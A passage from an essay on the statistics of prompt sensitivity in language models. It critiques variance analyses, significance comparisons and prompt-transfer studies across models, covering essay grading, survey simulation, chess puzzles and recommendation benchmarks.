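In the main analysis the shared part is only 14 per cent. Most of the variance comes from models making errors on different lessons. Choosing a different model or prompt cannot fix this, because none is better on all lessons. With three more tasks the shared part rises to 45 per cent, largely because the tasks themselves differ more. The claim that models share their errors is therefore much stronger for the larger set of tasks than for the set that produced the 15 per cent figure.

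The prompt's own share of the variance is also very uncertain. The central estimate is 2 per cent, with an interval from 0 to 58 per cent. Hardy and Kim take the long upper tail as a sign that prompts are brittle, meaning that they occasionally do great damage. A simpler explanation is that three prompts are too few to estimate a variance well.

### Designs that leave the interaction out

All these analyses could report an interaction between model and prompt because the researchers ran several models on the same prompts and gave the interaction a term of its own. Many studies do only one of the two. If a study uses a single model M, the equation becomes

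y(M,p) = [c + a(M)] + [b(p) + i(M,p)]

and the data contain only the two sums in brackets. What the study calls the prompt's effect is the second, which mixes the effect common to all models with the part peculiar to M. More prompts or more runs will measure the sum more precisely but never divide it. Treating several named models as fixed is different, because the table still has several rows.

In Messing's safety data, three models acted as judges, classifying responses to 141 test prompts as safe or unsafe, with five wordings of the instructions, three temperature settings (which control the randomness of sampling) and eight repetitions. The wording accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variance. The largest component, at 44 per cent (87 per cent on the log-odds scale), was the interaction between judge and item, meaning that the judges disagreed about which responses were unsafe.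 A study with one judge could not have detected this disagreement, and Messing estimates that relying on a single judge raises the variance of the final safety score by 55 per cent.

The interaction between model and prompt can also decide a ranking. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models on command-line tasks. Each model works through a harness, a program that gives it instructions and passes results back. Messing treated harnesses as variants of the prompt and compared 17 models under six harnesses. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The leaderboard's margins of error reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks. Under those margins, 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models had intervals that did not overlap. When Messing added the uncertainty from tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

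Other studies include several models but omit the interaction between model and prompt. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits only main effects for brand, language, model provider and prompt. Any interaction therefore falls into the residual along with the noise, and the paper cautions against treating that residual as only noise between repeated runs.

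*Brittlebench*, a framework from Meta by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), loses the interaction in a third way. The researchers altered questions from standard tests without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typing errors, quotation marks or blank lines. They then divided the variance in each model's right and wrong answers into the variance between questions, which reflects differences in difficulty, and the average variance across the altered versions of each question. A model's brittleness is the second part's share of the total, which is roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

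In this arrangement the prompts are *nested* within questions, so the second part combines everything that can change the answer to a given question. It includes the effects of alterations that make answers to all questions slightly worse, the effects of those that make answers to a few questions much worse, and chance. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they describe the figure as an upper bound. Because they divided the variance separately for each model, the division has no term for models reacting differently to the same alteration.

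Their other results show that such differences are large. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 per cent of cases, although with one run each, some of those changes will be due to chance. The worst form of padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points over six tests, while the worst paraphrase didn't lower them at all. GPT-5 showed the reverse pattern, losing 0.8 points from padding and 5.7 from paraphrasing, so two models could have the same brittleness score but opposite weaknesses.

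## Essay grading: which part of a prompt matters for which model

The variance studies treated each prompt as a single unit, but an essay-grading prompt has parts that can be changed separately, such as the marking criteria and the instructions for arriving at a mark. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) varied three such parts in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* to find out which ones affect accuracy and whether they are the same for every model.

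They used 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three British universities, about 50 from each, which human examiners had already marked on a percentage scale. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash graded every essay under 27 prompts. These were all the combinations of three dimensions with three levels each:

- Criteria: no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full marking rubric for the assignment.
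- Calibration: nothing, information on how marks are usually distributed, or that information plus a warning that language models bunch marks near the mean.
- Strategy: give a mark directly, assess three aspects of the essay separately and then combine them, or choose a grade band first and weigh the evidence for and against it.

The measure of accuracy was the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the model's marks and the examiners'. Giving every essay the average mark would produce an error of about 7 marks at two of the universities and 11 at the third.

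### One analysis per model

For each model, Corsi and colleagues divided the variance of its 27 errors among the three dimensions, leaving interactions between the dimensions out. The shares, in per cent with 95 per cent intervals, were:

| Dimension | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | at most 5 | at most 17 | 57 (29 to 78) |
| Calibration | 24 (3 to 48) | at most 17 | at most 11 |
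| Strategy | 32 (6 to 56) | 35 (8 to 60) | at most 11 |

The paper gives figures only for the four significant shares. The upper limits in the other cells follow from the reported significance levels, because a larger share would have changed at least one of those levels.

Corsi and colleagues conclude that "no universal prompt recipe exists" for these models because dimensions that are significant for one model are non-significant for another. But they ran three separate analyses, none of which compares one model with another.

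### Significant on one model, not on another

Gelman (2005), in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, uses a small example to explain the problem. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant. The difference between the estimates is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so there is little evidence that the two effects differ.

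The mistake is common. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from leading journals and found 157 in which the researchers could have made it. They made it in 79 and tested the difference properly in the other 78. The review also covers claims that an effect is specific to one brain area, which need a direct comparison with the other areas. Claims that an effect is specific to one model likewise need a direct comparison with the other models.

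Chance alone can easily produce a table like the one for the essays. If a dimension had exactly the same effect on all three models, and each analysis had an even chance of detecting it, three independent analyses would disagree three times out of four. An even chance is a reasonable assumption, because with 27 conditions, a dimension that truly accounted for 15 per cent of the variance would reach significance less than half the time.

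The criteria account for 57 per cent of the variance on Gemini and at most 5 per cent on Claude, a difference large enough that it is probably real. The evidence that calibration matters more for Claude than for GPT is much weaker, because Claude's 24 per cent could be as low as 3 and GPT's non-significant share could be as high as 17.

However, a real difference in shares need not be a difference in effects. Each share measures one dimension relative to everything else that changes the same model's errors. If the full rubric improved two models by the same amount, the criteria would still have a smaller share on whichever model reacted more to strategy. Shares also don't show whether a change helps or harms. Strategy accounts for about a third of the variance on both Claude and GPT, but the strategy that helps one could harm the other, and the paper does not report the average error for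 each strategy, which would settle this.

A second analysis of the individual marks helps with the first of these problems. The three dimensions together explained 2.0 per cent of the variation for Gemini (1.5 from the criteria alone), 1.2 per cent for Claude and 0.4 per cent for GPT. Relative to the unexplained variation, the criteria alone affected Gemini's marks more than all three dimensions affected GPT's. This is better evidence than the pattern of significance, though it again comes from one analysis per model.

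With the existing data, a single analysis of all 81 conditions could directly test whether the effect of each dimension depends on the model, as the creativity study did for whole prompts. It would also leave 60 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise, compared with 20 in each separate analysis.

Even a significant interaction would need careful interpretation, because the readout alone can create one, as squared errors did with the classroom ratings. A prompt that adds a few marks to every essay can reduce a harsh model's error and increase a generous one's, so an institution choosing a prompt by its error would want it only for the harsh model.

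### The gap between best and worst

Corsi and colleagues also report the best and worst condition at each university:

| University | Best | Worst | Average mark for every essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 (Gemini) | 10.94 (Claude) | 6.95 |
| B | 9.74 (GPT) | 13.89 (Gemini) | 11.44 |
| C | 6.40 (Gemini) | 10.19 (Claude) | 7.02 |

The model changes along with the prompt in every row, so the gaps of 3.8 to 5.1 marks don't measure the effect of the prompt alone, although the paper attributes them to a badly chosen prompt. The gap at university A is y(Claude, p) − y(Gemini, q), which contains the difference between the models, the difference between the prompts and the interaction. The published figures aren't enough to separate the three.

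Choosing the lowest and highest of 81 measured errors also exaggerates the gap, because sampling error usually makes the best condition look better than it is and the worst look worse. Corsi and colleagues call their figure an upper bound and have reserved 611 other essays for a later check. The bias could be large. With 50 essays, the standard error of a root-mean-square error is about a tenth of its value, so about 0.8 for an error of 8. If all 81 conditions were equally good and their sampling errors were independent, the lowest and highest measured errors would still differ by almost 4 marks on average. Every condition uses the same essays, so the sampling errors are not independent, which makes the bias smaller by an unknown amount.

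In the paper's defence, Corsi and colleagues point out that the best conditions beat the average-mark baseline and the worst ones lose to it. But picking the extremes from a set of conditions scattered around the baseline would give the same result. Their argument is stronger for the worst conditions, which do worse than the baseline by roughly 2.5 to 4 marks, than for the best, which beat it by 0.6 to 1.7. We can therefore be fairly confident that some combinations of model and prompt grade badly, but less confident that the best ones grade well.

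The paper's other main finding, that the best prompt differs between universities even for one model, has the same weakness. Gemini's best prompts at universities A and C use the same calibration and strategy, but one includes the full rubric and the other has no rubric. Each ranked first in a comparison based on about 50 essays.

### Testing the difference directly

Two papers from November 2026 test whether prompt effects differ between models. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash predict how 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey, a large American survey, had answered two questions. One was on whether vaccines are safe and the other on confidence in the federal government to ensure their safety. The models received each person's age, sex, education,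 income, religion and party identification. Six prompts put the party first, in the middle or last, in either a casual or a formal style.

Huang and Lee mainly used weighted kappa and the Wasserstein distance. Weighted kappa measures how well predictions agree with individual people's answers, corrected for chance, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The Wasserstein distance compares the overall distribution of predicted answers with the real one. It is the average number of scale points the predicted answers would have to move for the two distributions to match.

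To compare two models, they drew 340 respondents at random with replacement, calculated how much a prompt change altered each model's readout for those respondents, and subtracted one change from the other. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the spread of the differences to get a confidence interval for the interaction. Two questions, four prompt changes and three pairs of models gave 24 comparisons for each readout. After correction for multiple testing, 9 of the 24 remained significant for the distance and 2 for kappa.

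Their results show that comparing significance levels would have been misleading. On the confidence question, moving the party to the front reduced the distance by 0.085 on GPT and 0.088 on Claude, both significant after correction, and by 0.018 on Gemini, which was not significant. These significance levels suggest that GPT and Claude both differ from Gemini. In the direct tests, the difference between Claude and Gemini (0.071) survived correction, but the one between GPT and Gemini (0.068) did not, because it was estimated less precisely.

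The same mistake can also hide a difference. When the party came last, the formal style increased Claude's distance on the same question by 0.038. This increase was not quite significant after correction, but it clearly differed from the decreases of 0.074 on GPT and 0.088 on Gemini. When Huang and Lee averaged over the three party positions, Claude's increase was significant.

An increase on one model and a decrease on the others is a sign reversal, so no change of scale can make the distance additive. The effect on the answers themselves could still be similar across models, as with the harsh and generous graders. This may have happened in another of Huang and Lee's experiments, which replaced the inflation-adjusted income figure in the casual prompt with the income bracket from the questionnaire. On vaccine safety, GPT's predictions moved 0.118 further from the real distribution and Claude's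 moved 0.132 closer. GPT had been predicting too much agreement that vaccines are safe and Claude too little, so a small shift towards agreement in both models would explain both changes.

Huang and Lee conclude that prompt changes can have consistent effects on individual agreement and model-specific effects on the distribution. The counts of 2 and 9 don't establish that contrast, because kappa may be harder to measure precisely. The formal style raised kappa on the confidence question by 0.078 on Claude and by 0.021 less on GPT, but the interval for that difference runs from −0.066 to 0.107. The effect on GPT could therefore be anything from zero to nearly twice the effect on Claude. Huang and Lee acknowledge that such results do not show equal gains. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence of consistency. Within single models, 23 of the 24 changes in kappa were positive, although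 these aren't independent evidence because the four prompt changes overlap.

The intervals also leave out variation between repeated runs of the models. When Huang and Lee reran the base and formal prompts one to two months later, the formal style's effect on GPT's kappa for the confidence question grew from 0.057 to 0.125. This change is larger than the estimated difference between GPT and Claude.

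### An interaction test that found nothing

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested for an interaction, found none, and then used an additive term. PILAPS is a set of 1,886 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese about what speakers mean beyond their literal words, as in irony or indirect requests. They gave it to eight models, four from Chinese developers and four from American ones. They used three prompting methods, each with three wordings: asking for the answer directly, asking for step-by-step reasoning first, and asking first about the speaker's thoughts and intentions.

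Wording had no significant overall effect on accuracy (p = 0.81) and no significant interaction with the models' origin (p = 0.36). Cao and colleagues therefore gave wording an additive term in their main analyses, assuming that it shifts the log-odds of a correct answer equally for every model.

The test covered only a small part of that assumption. With eight models and three wordings, the interaction has (8 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 14 degrees of freedom, and comparing two groups of models uses 2 of them. If a wording helped one Chinese model and harmed another, the two effects would cancel within the group.

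A similar cancellation did occur between prompting methods. Accuracy, in per cent over all models and both languages, was:

| Method | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.18 | 64.99 | 65.26 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65.79 | 66.35 | 64.84 |
| Speaker's intentions | 66.84 | 66.83 | 68.45 |

The third wording was the worst for step-by-step reasoning and the best for speaker's intentions. Averaged over the three methods, the wordings differed by only about 0.2 points. Cao and colleagues tested each method separately and found significant effects of wording for both reasoning methods (p < 0.001 and p = 0.006). The additive term probably did little harm, since most of their main analyses used only direct answers, where the wordings barely differed. But the p-value of 0.36 is a poor reason to assume that rewording a reasoning prompt affects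 all eight models alike.

The effect of the method seems to vary by model. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy in English from 53.0 to 57.9 per cent and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 59.0 to 58.1, though the drop is small enough that it could be due to chance.

### How much data an interaction needs

Interactions are harder to detect than main effects. Suppose a researcher divides N answers equally among the four combinations of two models and two prompts, and answers within each combination have a standard deviation of σ. The prompt's main effect is the difference between the means of two halves of the data, with a standard error of 2σ/√N. The interaction is a difference of differences between the means of four quarters, with a standard error of 4σ/√N, twice as large.

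Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, also assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. The interaction is then four times smaller than the main effect relative to its standard error, so detecting it equally often takes 4² = 16 times as much data. An experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the main effect has a 10 per cent chance of detecting this interaction. Estimates of the interaction that reach significance are on average more than three times too large.

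Larger interactions are easier to detect. If a prompt change works on one model and does nothing on the other, the interaction is twice the main effect, and detecting it takes no more data than detecting the main effect. But researchers often choose a sample size for detecting an effect in a single model. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect in one group. Adding a second group of the same size, in which the effect is absent, gives only a 51 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the effect shrinks by 70 per cent instead of disappearing, an 80 per cent chance requires four times as many observations per cell as the original study.

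The essay experiment was also too small to show whether the three dimensions add up within one model. Corsi and colleagues tested the interactions between pairs of dimensions and found none significant, but including those terms left only 8 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. If only one of the three interactions had been present, it would have had to account for about two thirds of the variance left over by the main effects to be detected. They say the null result is not evidence that interactions are absent, but they still take it as support for treating the additive description as a reasonable approximation.

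Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they test whether a drug works equally well in different groups of patients. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that trials are rarely large enough to detect interactions, so a non-significant test can give "a false sense of consistency". According to *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, researchers sometimes relax the significance threshold from 5 to 10 per cent for this reason. The higher threshold catches more real interactions, but a non-significant result still doesn't show that the effects are equal.

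Evidence for an additive split has to come from the confidence interval. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference in the prompt's effect between models would matter, say one percentage point of accuracy, and then checks whether the whole interval for the interaction lies between −1 and +1. A p-value of 0.36 can occur whether the interval lies within these limits or extends far beyond them.

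## Optimised prompts: whether a good prompt stays good on another model

Developers often tune a prompt on one model and later transfer it to a newer or cheaper one. Such transfers test the claim that a prompt's quality doesn't depend on the model. If prompt and model effects are additive, a prompt that gains five points on one model gains five on every other. A weaker version of the claim is that the size of the gain can vary, but the best prompt for one model is also the best for the others.

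Tuned prompts are a hard test of either version. A prompt optimiser is a program that produces candidate prompts, usually by having a language model propose changes, then scores them on training questions and keeps the best. Because it scores the candidates on a single model m, it searches for the highest b(p) + i(m,p) and cannot separate the two terms. Part of the winning prompt's score therefore tends to come from an interaction with m that other models may not share.

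### How far models agree about the same prompts

The early work compared fixed sets of prompts. In 2022, researchers put the same worked examples into different orders and scored each order on two sizes of one model. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.05, so the scores from one size were almost useless for predicting the best order for the other. Vera Zúñiga cites two similar results from 2024. Sclar and colleagues found that the performance of prompt formats correlates only weakly between models, and Voronov and colleagues found that the best templates do not transfer even within one model family.

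Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, measured agreement among seven models. They took a set of everyday requests, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each and corrected these by hand. A language-model judge scored the answers, which gave each model a ranking of the eleven wordings of every request. Kendall's W summarizes how well k rankings of n prompts agree:

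W = 12 Σ(R_i − R̄)² / (k²(n³ − n))

Here R_i is the sum of prompt i's ranks across the k models, and R̄ is the average of these sums. W is 1 when the prompts rank in the same order on every model, which puts the sums as far apart as possible, and 0 when high and low ranks cancel so that the sums are equal.

W averaged 0.238 over all seven models, 0.443 for the three Llama models and 0.548 for the two Gemma models. Cao, Cai and colleagues see more consistency within families than across them. But these values are not comparable, because unrelated rankings from k models produce an average W of 1/k, which is 0.14 for seven models, 0.33 for three and 0.50 for two. The average rank correlation between pairs of models, which equals (kW − 1)/(k − 1), is comparable because unrelated rankings give an average of 0 for any number of models. It is 0.11 for all seven models, 0.16 for the Llama models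 and 0.10 for the Gemma models. Belonging to the same family therefore made little difference, and the rankings for any two models agreed only slightly. The two Gemma models had the same worst wording for 13 per cent of requests, compared with about 9 per cent expected by chance.

Some of the disagreement is noise, because each rank depends on how a judge scored the answer to a single request. So the true correlation is probably higher than 0.11.

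Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, called the loss from such disagreement "model drifting" and proposed a mapping that turns a prompt for one model into a prompt for another. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* describes automatic translation of this kind on a workload of 128,000 labelled items. The translated prompts did as well as expert-written prompts and needed 97 per cent less manual revision. Instructions about the task's meaning carried over reliably between model families, but rules about output structure and provider-specific formatting habits needed adapting.

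Translating a prompt for another model can prevent much of the loss in performance, but translation is needed only because no single prompt is best on every model. A prompt's quality therefore depends on the model as well as the prompt.

### Three transfer matrices

Several studies from 2026 tuned prompts on multiple models and then ran each prompt on the others. The results form a matrix, with each model's own prompt on the diagonal and the other models' prompts everywhere else.

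*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 400 deliberately difficult items. For each item, the models had to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers optimised a prompt for each model using GEPA, in which a language model reflects on errors and rewrites the instructions, and then tried that prompt on the other ten. Across these 110 pairings, a borrowed prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 per cent compared with the ordinary instructions. Model A's prompt could also help model B even when B's prompt did nothing for A.

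On average, borrowed prompts left 90.4 per cent of a model's answers unchanged. With so few changes among 400 items, the standard error for a typical cell is up to about 1.5 points, so individual cells are not very informative. The average still shows no sign of a general benefit.

In a second experiment, Chlenski and colleagues gave all eleven models the same ten alternative instructions and recorded how far each instruction moved the log-odds of an answer on individual items. Averaged over all pairs of models, the movements on one model explained only 9 per cent of the variance in the movements on another. Even two models that give nearly the same answers can react differently to the same change of prompt. The log-odds of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shared 84 per cent of their variance, but the effects of new instructions on those log-odds shared only about 10 per cent.

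Transfer was more successful in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* by Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026). They ran six optimisers on eight models, starting from a one-sentence instruction to find the best move, and tested the resulting prompts on 559 chess puzzles. For each of seven models, they took the prompt with the highest test score and ran it on the other seven models. The eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed no prompt because its best one was the unchanged starting instruction.

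Of the 49 pairs, 31 improved, 16 got worse and 2 did not change. If the pairs were independent and borrowed prompts were as likely to harm as to help, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. But each prompt supplies seven pairs, so they are not independent, and the evidence for a general benefit is weaker than that.

Some prompts transferred much better than others. The one tuned on Jev 1.13, which solves only 7 per cent of the puzzles, improved all seven other models by 0.18 to 3.10 points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5 to 17.6 per cent, while the best optimiser working on DeepSeek directly reached an average of 16.3. The prompt tuned on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the seven others. If those losses are real, the prompt's effect changes sign between models.

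Jev's prompt may have worked so well on other models because Jev chooses from a list of legal moves. Jev cannot make formatting mistakes, so an optimiser can raise its score only by improving its choice of moves, and guidance that does this may help other models too. This is a conjecture, since no other model in the study works the same way.

Lesort and colleagues chose each prompt from as many as 18 optimisation runs by its score on the same puzzles they used to measure transfer. Some of the prompts' advantage on the models they were optimised for is therefore luck, and the prompts are probably less model-specific than the results suggest.

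Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, avoided this bias by selecting prompts on one set of problems and testing them on another. They ran four small models with and without a reasoning step and collected the problems where reasoning changed the outcome. They then used two larger models to identify why and condense the lessons into advice that added about 56 tokens to the prompt. One piece of advice was to check the input types before tracing what a program does.

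The four models form 12 ordered pairs, and the four tasks had four or five test sets each, which gives 228 transfers. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

| Task | Advice from the model itself | Advice from another model | Transfers that helped | Transfers that harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting exceptions | +6.0 | +4.4 | 48 of 60 | 9 |
| Writing code | +3.6 | +2.7 | 34 of 48 | 9 |
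| Predicting a program's input | +3.5 | −0.7 | 32 of 60 | 25 |
| Predicting a program's output | +0.8 | −0.7 | 34 of 60 | 25 |
| All tasks | +3.5 | +1.3 | 148 of 228 | 68 |

### A shared part and a specific part

The bottom row of the table shows a positive average for borrowed prompts and a higher one for a model's own. To see what this implies, let q be a prompt tuned on model D and p the ordinary prompt. The gain from q on any model R is

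gain(R,q) = [b(q) − b(p)] + [i(R,q) − i(R,p)]

The first bracket is the same for every model. If the second bracket were always zero, a prompt would gain as much on other models as on its own, and the first two columns of the table would match. They differ by 2.2 points, so part of the gain is specific to the model. Interactions average zero over the models, so if the first bracket were zero, a gain of 3.5 points on one of the four models would mean an average loss of about 1.2 on the other three. Those three gained 1.3 on average instead, so part of the gain is shared.

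The size of the shared part depends on how it is defined. A prompt gains 3.5 points on the model it was tuned on and 1.3 points, or 37 per cent as much, when borrowed for another model. The main effect averages over all four models, including the one used for tuning, so it is (3.5 + 3 × 1.3)/4 = 1.85 points, or 53 per cent. A developer who wants to know how much a borrowed prompt will help needs the 37 per cent figure.

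About three quarters of the gain carried over in predicting exceptions and in writing code, and none in the other two tasks, so neither percentage holds for any single task. In the two tasks where no gain carried over, the median transfer was slightly positive (0.6 and 1.0 points) but the mean was negative. Most borrowed prompts made little difference there, and a minority did considerable harm.

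Faisal and colleagues also asked whether advice transfers because models make the same mistakes. Borrowed advice corrected 21.3 per cent of the failures the two models shared and 47.3 per cent of those only the receiving model made. They take this as evidence against the explanation. The comparison is not quite fair, because the problems that only the receiving model failed are probably easier. The models also sampled their answers with some randomness, so a second attempt at an easier problem would often succeed without any advice.

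The average result for a set of prompts can also hide large differences between individual prompts. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) describes 200 prompts tuned to make Mistral-7B produce false statements. As a set, they remained effective on four other models. But only 20 of the 200 scored at least 80 on the judge's scale for all five models, and 33 reached that score for exactly one. The set can therefore be reused as a general stress test, but finding a particular model's worst failures requires searching on that model.

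### Prompts that usually transfer

Prompts transfer better to other models when the task is mainly to convey what the user wants. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) started with a 1,749-character worked example of how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. For each of six open models, a program kept deleting pieces of the text as long as the model still produced the same formulas. This removed 65 per cent of the characters on average. The researchers then ran each shortened prompt on the other five models.

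At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, 22 of the 30 pairs gave output in the expected form. At temperature 0.5, 28 did. Among the pairs that gave output in the expected form, accuracy averaged 78 per cent at temperature 0 and 75 per cent at 0.5. If the failed pairs count as zero, the averages fall to 57 and 70 per cent.

Very short prompts transferred worst. Llama 3.3 70B's prompt of about 29 tokens averaged 49 per cent on other models at temperature 0, while Gemma 2 9B's prompt of about 90 tokens averaged 97 per cent. Qwen 2.5 32B's 63-token prompt did not work on any other model, but the 97-token prompt from its run at temperature 0.5 averaged 93 per cent. When a model can infer missing text, the program can delete that text even though other models still need it.

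Alfageeh and colleagues call Gemma 2 9B a "universal encoder", because its prompts work on every other model, and Qwen 2.5 72B a "universal decoder", because it can use most other models' prompts. In a table with models as rows and prompts as columns, Gemma's prompts have a high column mean and Qwen has a high row mean, which are the two main effects. The results give some support to an additive description, but they come from one narrow task with two test requests. The experiment also tests only whether a prompt keeps working on another model, which is easier than keeping an extra gain on a difficult task.

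Even unreadable prompts can transfer to other models. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes 100 mostly unintelligible strings that a program had optimised on Vicuna, an open model, to produce the same kind of response as ordinary requests. When GPT-4 judged other models' responses to these strings, more than half the strings received the top rating on every model except Claude 3 Haiku. This suggests that models share more than their understanding of ordinary sentences.

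Cheng, Li and colleagues found in *S2LPP* that models of different sizes prefer similar question-answering templates, consistently enough for a small model to choose one for a larger model. This conflicts with Voronov and colleagues' result on templates. It is easier to reconcile with the low agreement that Cao, Cai and colleagues found, because they ranked wordings of single requests, while template scores average over many questions.

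Prompting optimised for one model can improve another in the same family even when prompt and model interact. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), prompting optimised for Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a bracket-matching task from 72.5 to 80 per cent, but Flash scored 91 per cent with the same prompting.

### A statistical model that allows only general effects

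A researcher can also look for prompts that work on all models by fitting one equation to the whole table. Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka (2025), in *Revisiting Prompt Engineering*, did this for product recommendation. Five inexpensive models ranked ten items for each of 1,600 users, under a baseline prompt and 20 alternatives. The equation was

accuracy = β₀ + β(prompt) + γ(user) + γ(model) + γ(metric) + ε

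The β terms are fixed effects of the prompts relative to the baseline, and the γ terms are random effects. Each prompt has one coefficient, and the equation has no interaction between prompt and model. It can therefore only describe a prompt as better in general, worse in general or not clearly different, even if the prompt's effect differs between models.

Kusano and colleagues report that three prompts were significantly better across all the data. ReAct is an instruction to alternate between observations and thoughts, Step-Back to consider the principles behind the question, and Rephrase to restate the task first. The table, calculated from the paper's averages, shows how each prompt changed the accuracy of the five models. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right item is placed nearer the top.

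| | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 | Nova Lite | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | +0.029 | +0.056 | −0.063 | −0.004 | −0.020 | 0.000 |
| Step-Back | +0.018 | +0.042 | +0.028 | +0.019 | −0.041 | +0.013 |
| Rephrase | +0.023 | +0.028 | +0.013 | +0.012 | +0.009 | +0.017 |

ReAct was the best prompt on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama and the worst on GPT-4o mini. All three changes are significant, so this is another sign reversal. ReAct had no effect on average, so its significant positive coefficient is puzzling, because the coefficient in this equation should equal the plain average when every model and user receives every prompt. Kusano and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models may have influenced the estimates more, but the equation doesn't give them extra weight.

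Leaving out the interaction also makes general effects look more certain than they are. The differences between models go into the residual ε, where they average out over thousands of individual results. But for a claim about models in general, the sample is only five models. If the five changes in each row are treated as that sample, Step-Back's mean gain is 0.013 with a standard error of 0.014, and Rephrase's is 0.017 with a standard error of 0.004. Rephrase helped all five models and is the only one of the three prompts with good evidence of a general benefit. An equation that let each prompt's coefficient vary between models could have shown this difference.

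### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

GPT-4o mini's poor result with ReAct is partly due to incomplete answers. With that prompt, 21.5 per cent of its outputs ranked three or fewer of the ten items, compared with 1.7 per cent at baseline, and Kusano and colleagues filled the gaps at random. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that problems of this kind create much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. Scoring software often searches for an answer in a fixed form or compares the probabilities of the answer options. A new prompt may lead one model to give a correct answer in a form the software misses, while another model keeps to the expected form. The scores then show an interaction between prompt and model even if both models answer correctly under both prompts.

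To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates that reworded the instructions or changed the answer format. They scored the answers with conventional software, where it was available, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005 when Gemini replaced the software.

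The researchers also checked whether different templates put the models in the same order. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open models:

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The objection is strong for ARC-Challenge, where most of the reordering disappears, but weaker for GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, where much of it remains. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 for GPQA, but that figure includes three additional commercial models, and models with a wider range of ability are easier to rank consistently. On the mathematics benchmark, where the software recognizes equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

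Individual answers can change with the template even when the average score is stable. People checked the answers that Gemma 2 gave to 50 questions from each of these three benchmarks. For 86 per cent of the ARC questions, the answer was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The same was true of only 52 per cent of the questions from GPQA, the hardest benchmark. The models always took the most probable token, so random variation between runs did not cause these changes.

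The experiment also doesn't test transfer directly, because Hua and colleagues asked whether the ranking of models stays the same across prompts, whereas transfer depends on whether the ranking of prompts stays the same across models. If the models differ widely in ability and the prompts hardly differ, the ranking of models can be nearly identical under every prompt even though the ranking of prompts is arbitrary. Cao, Cai and colleagues also used a language-model judge, and their seven models still barely agreed on the best wording.

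The objection applies to some transfer matrices more than others. Chlenski and colleagues read answers from label probabilities, which is one of the methods Hua and colleagues criticize. The chess study counted answers in the wrong format as failures, but DeepSeek's moves were illegal or unreadable in only 1.3 per cent of calls under the baseline prompt. Repairing those would probably not account for the 3.1 points it gained from Jev's prompt. Faisal and colleagues ran the generated code against tests, which is a fairly direct check of whether it works. The objection does not apply to a readout with no right or wrong answers, such as the one Vera Zúñiga uses.

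Whether a formatting failure should count depends on the purpose of the measurement. Counting it is misleading in a study of what models know. But for a company whose software has to read the output, an answer in the wrong format is a real failure. If a prompt prevents that failure on one model and causes it on another, that is a real interaction between prompt and model.

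## Small cues: adding up the parts of a prompt within one model

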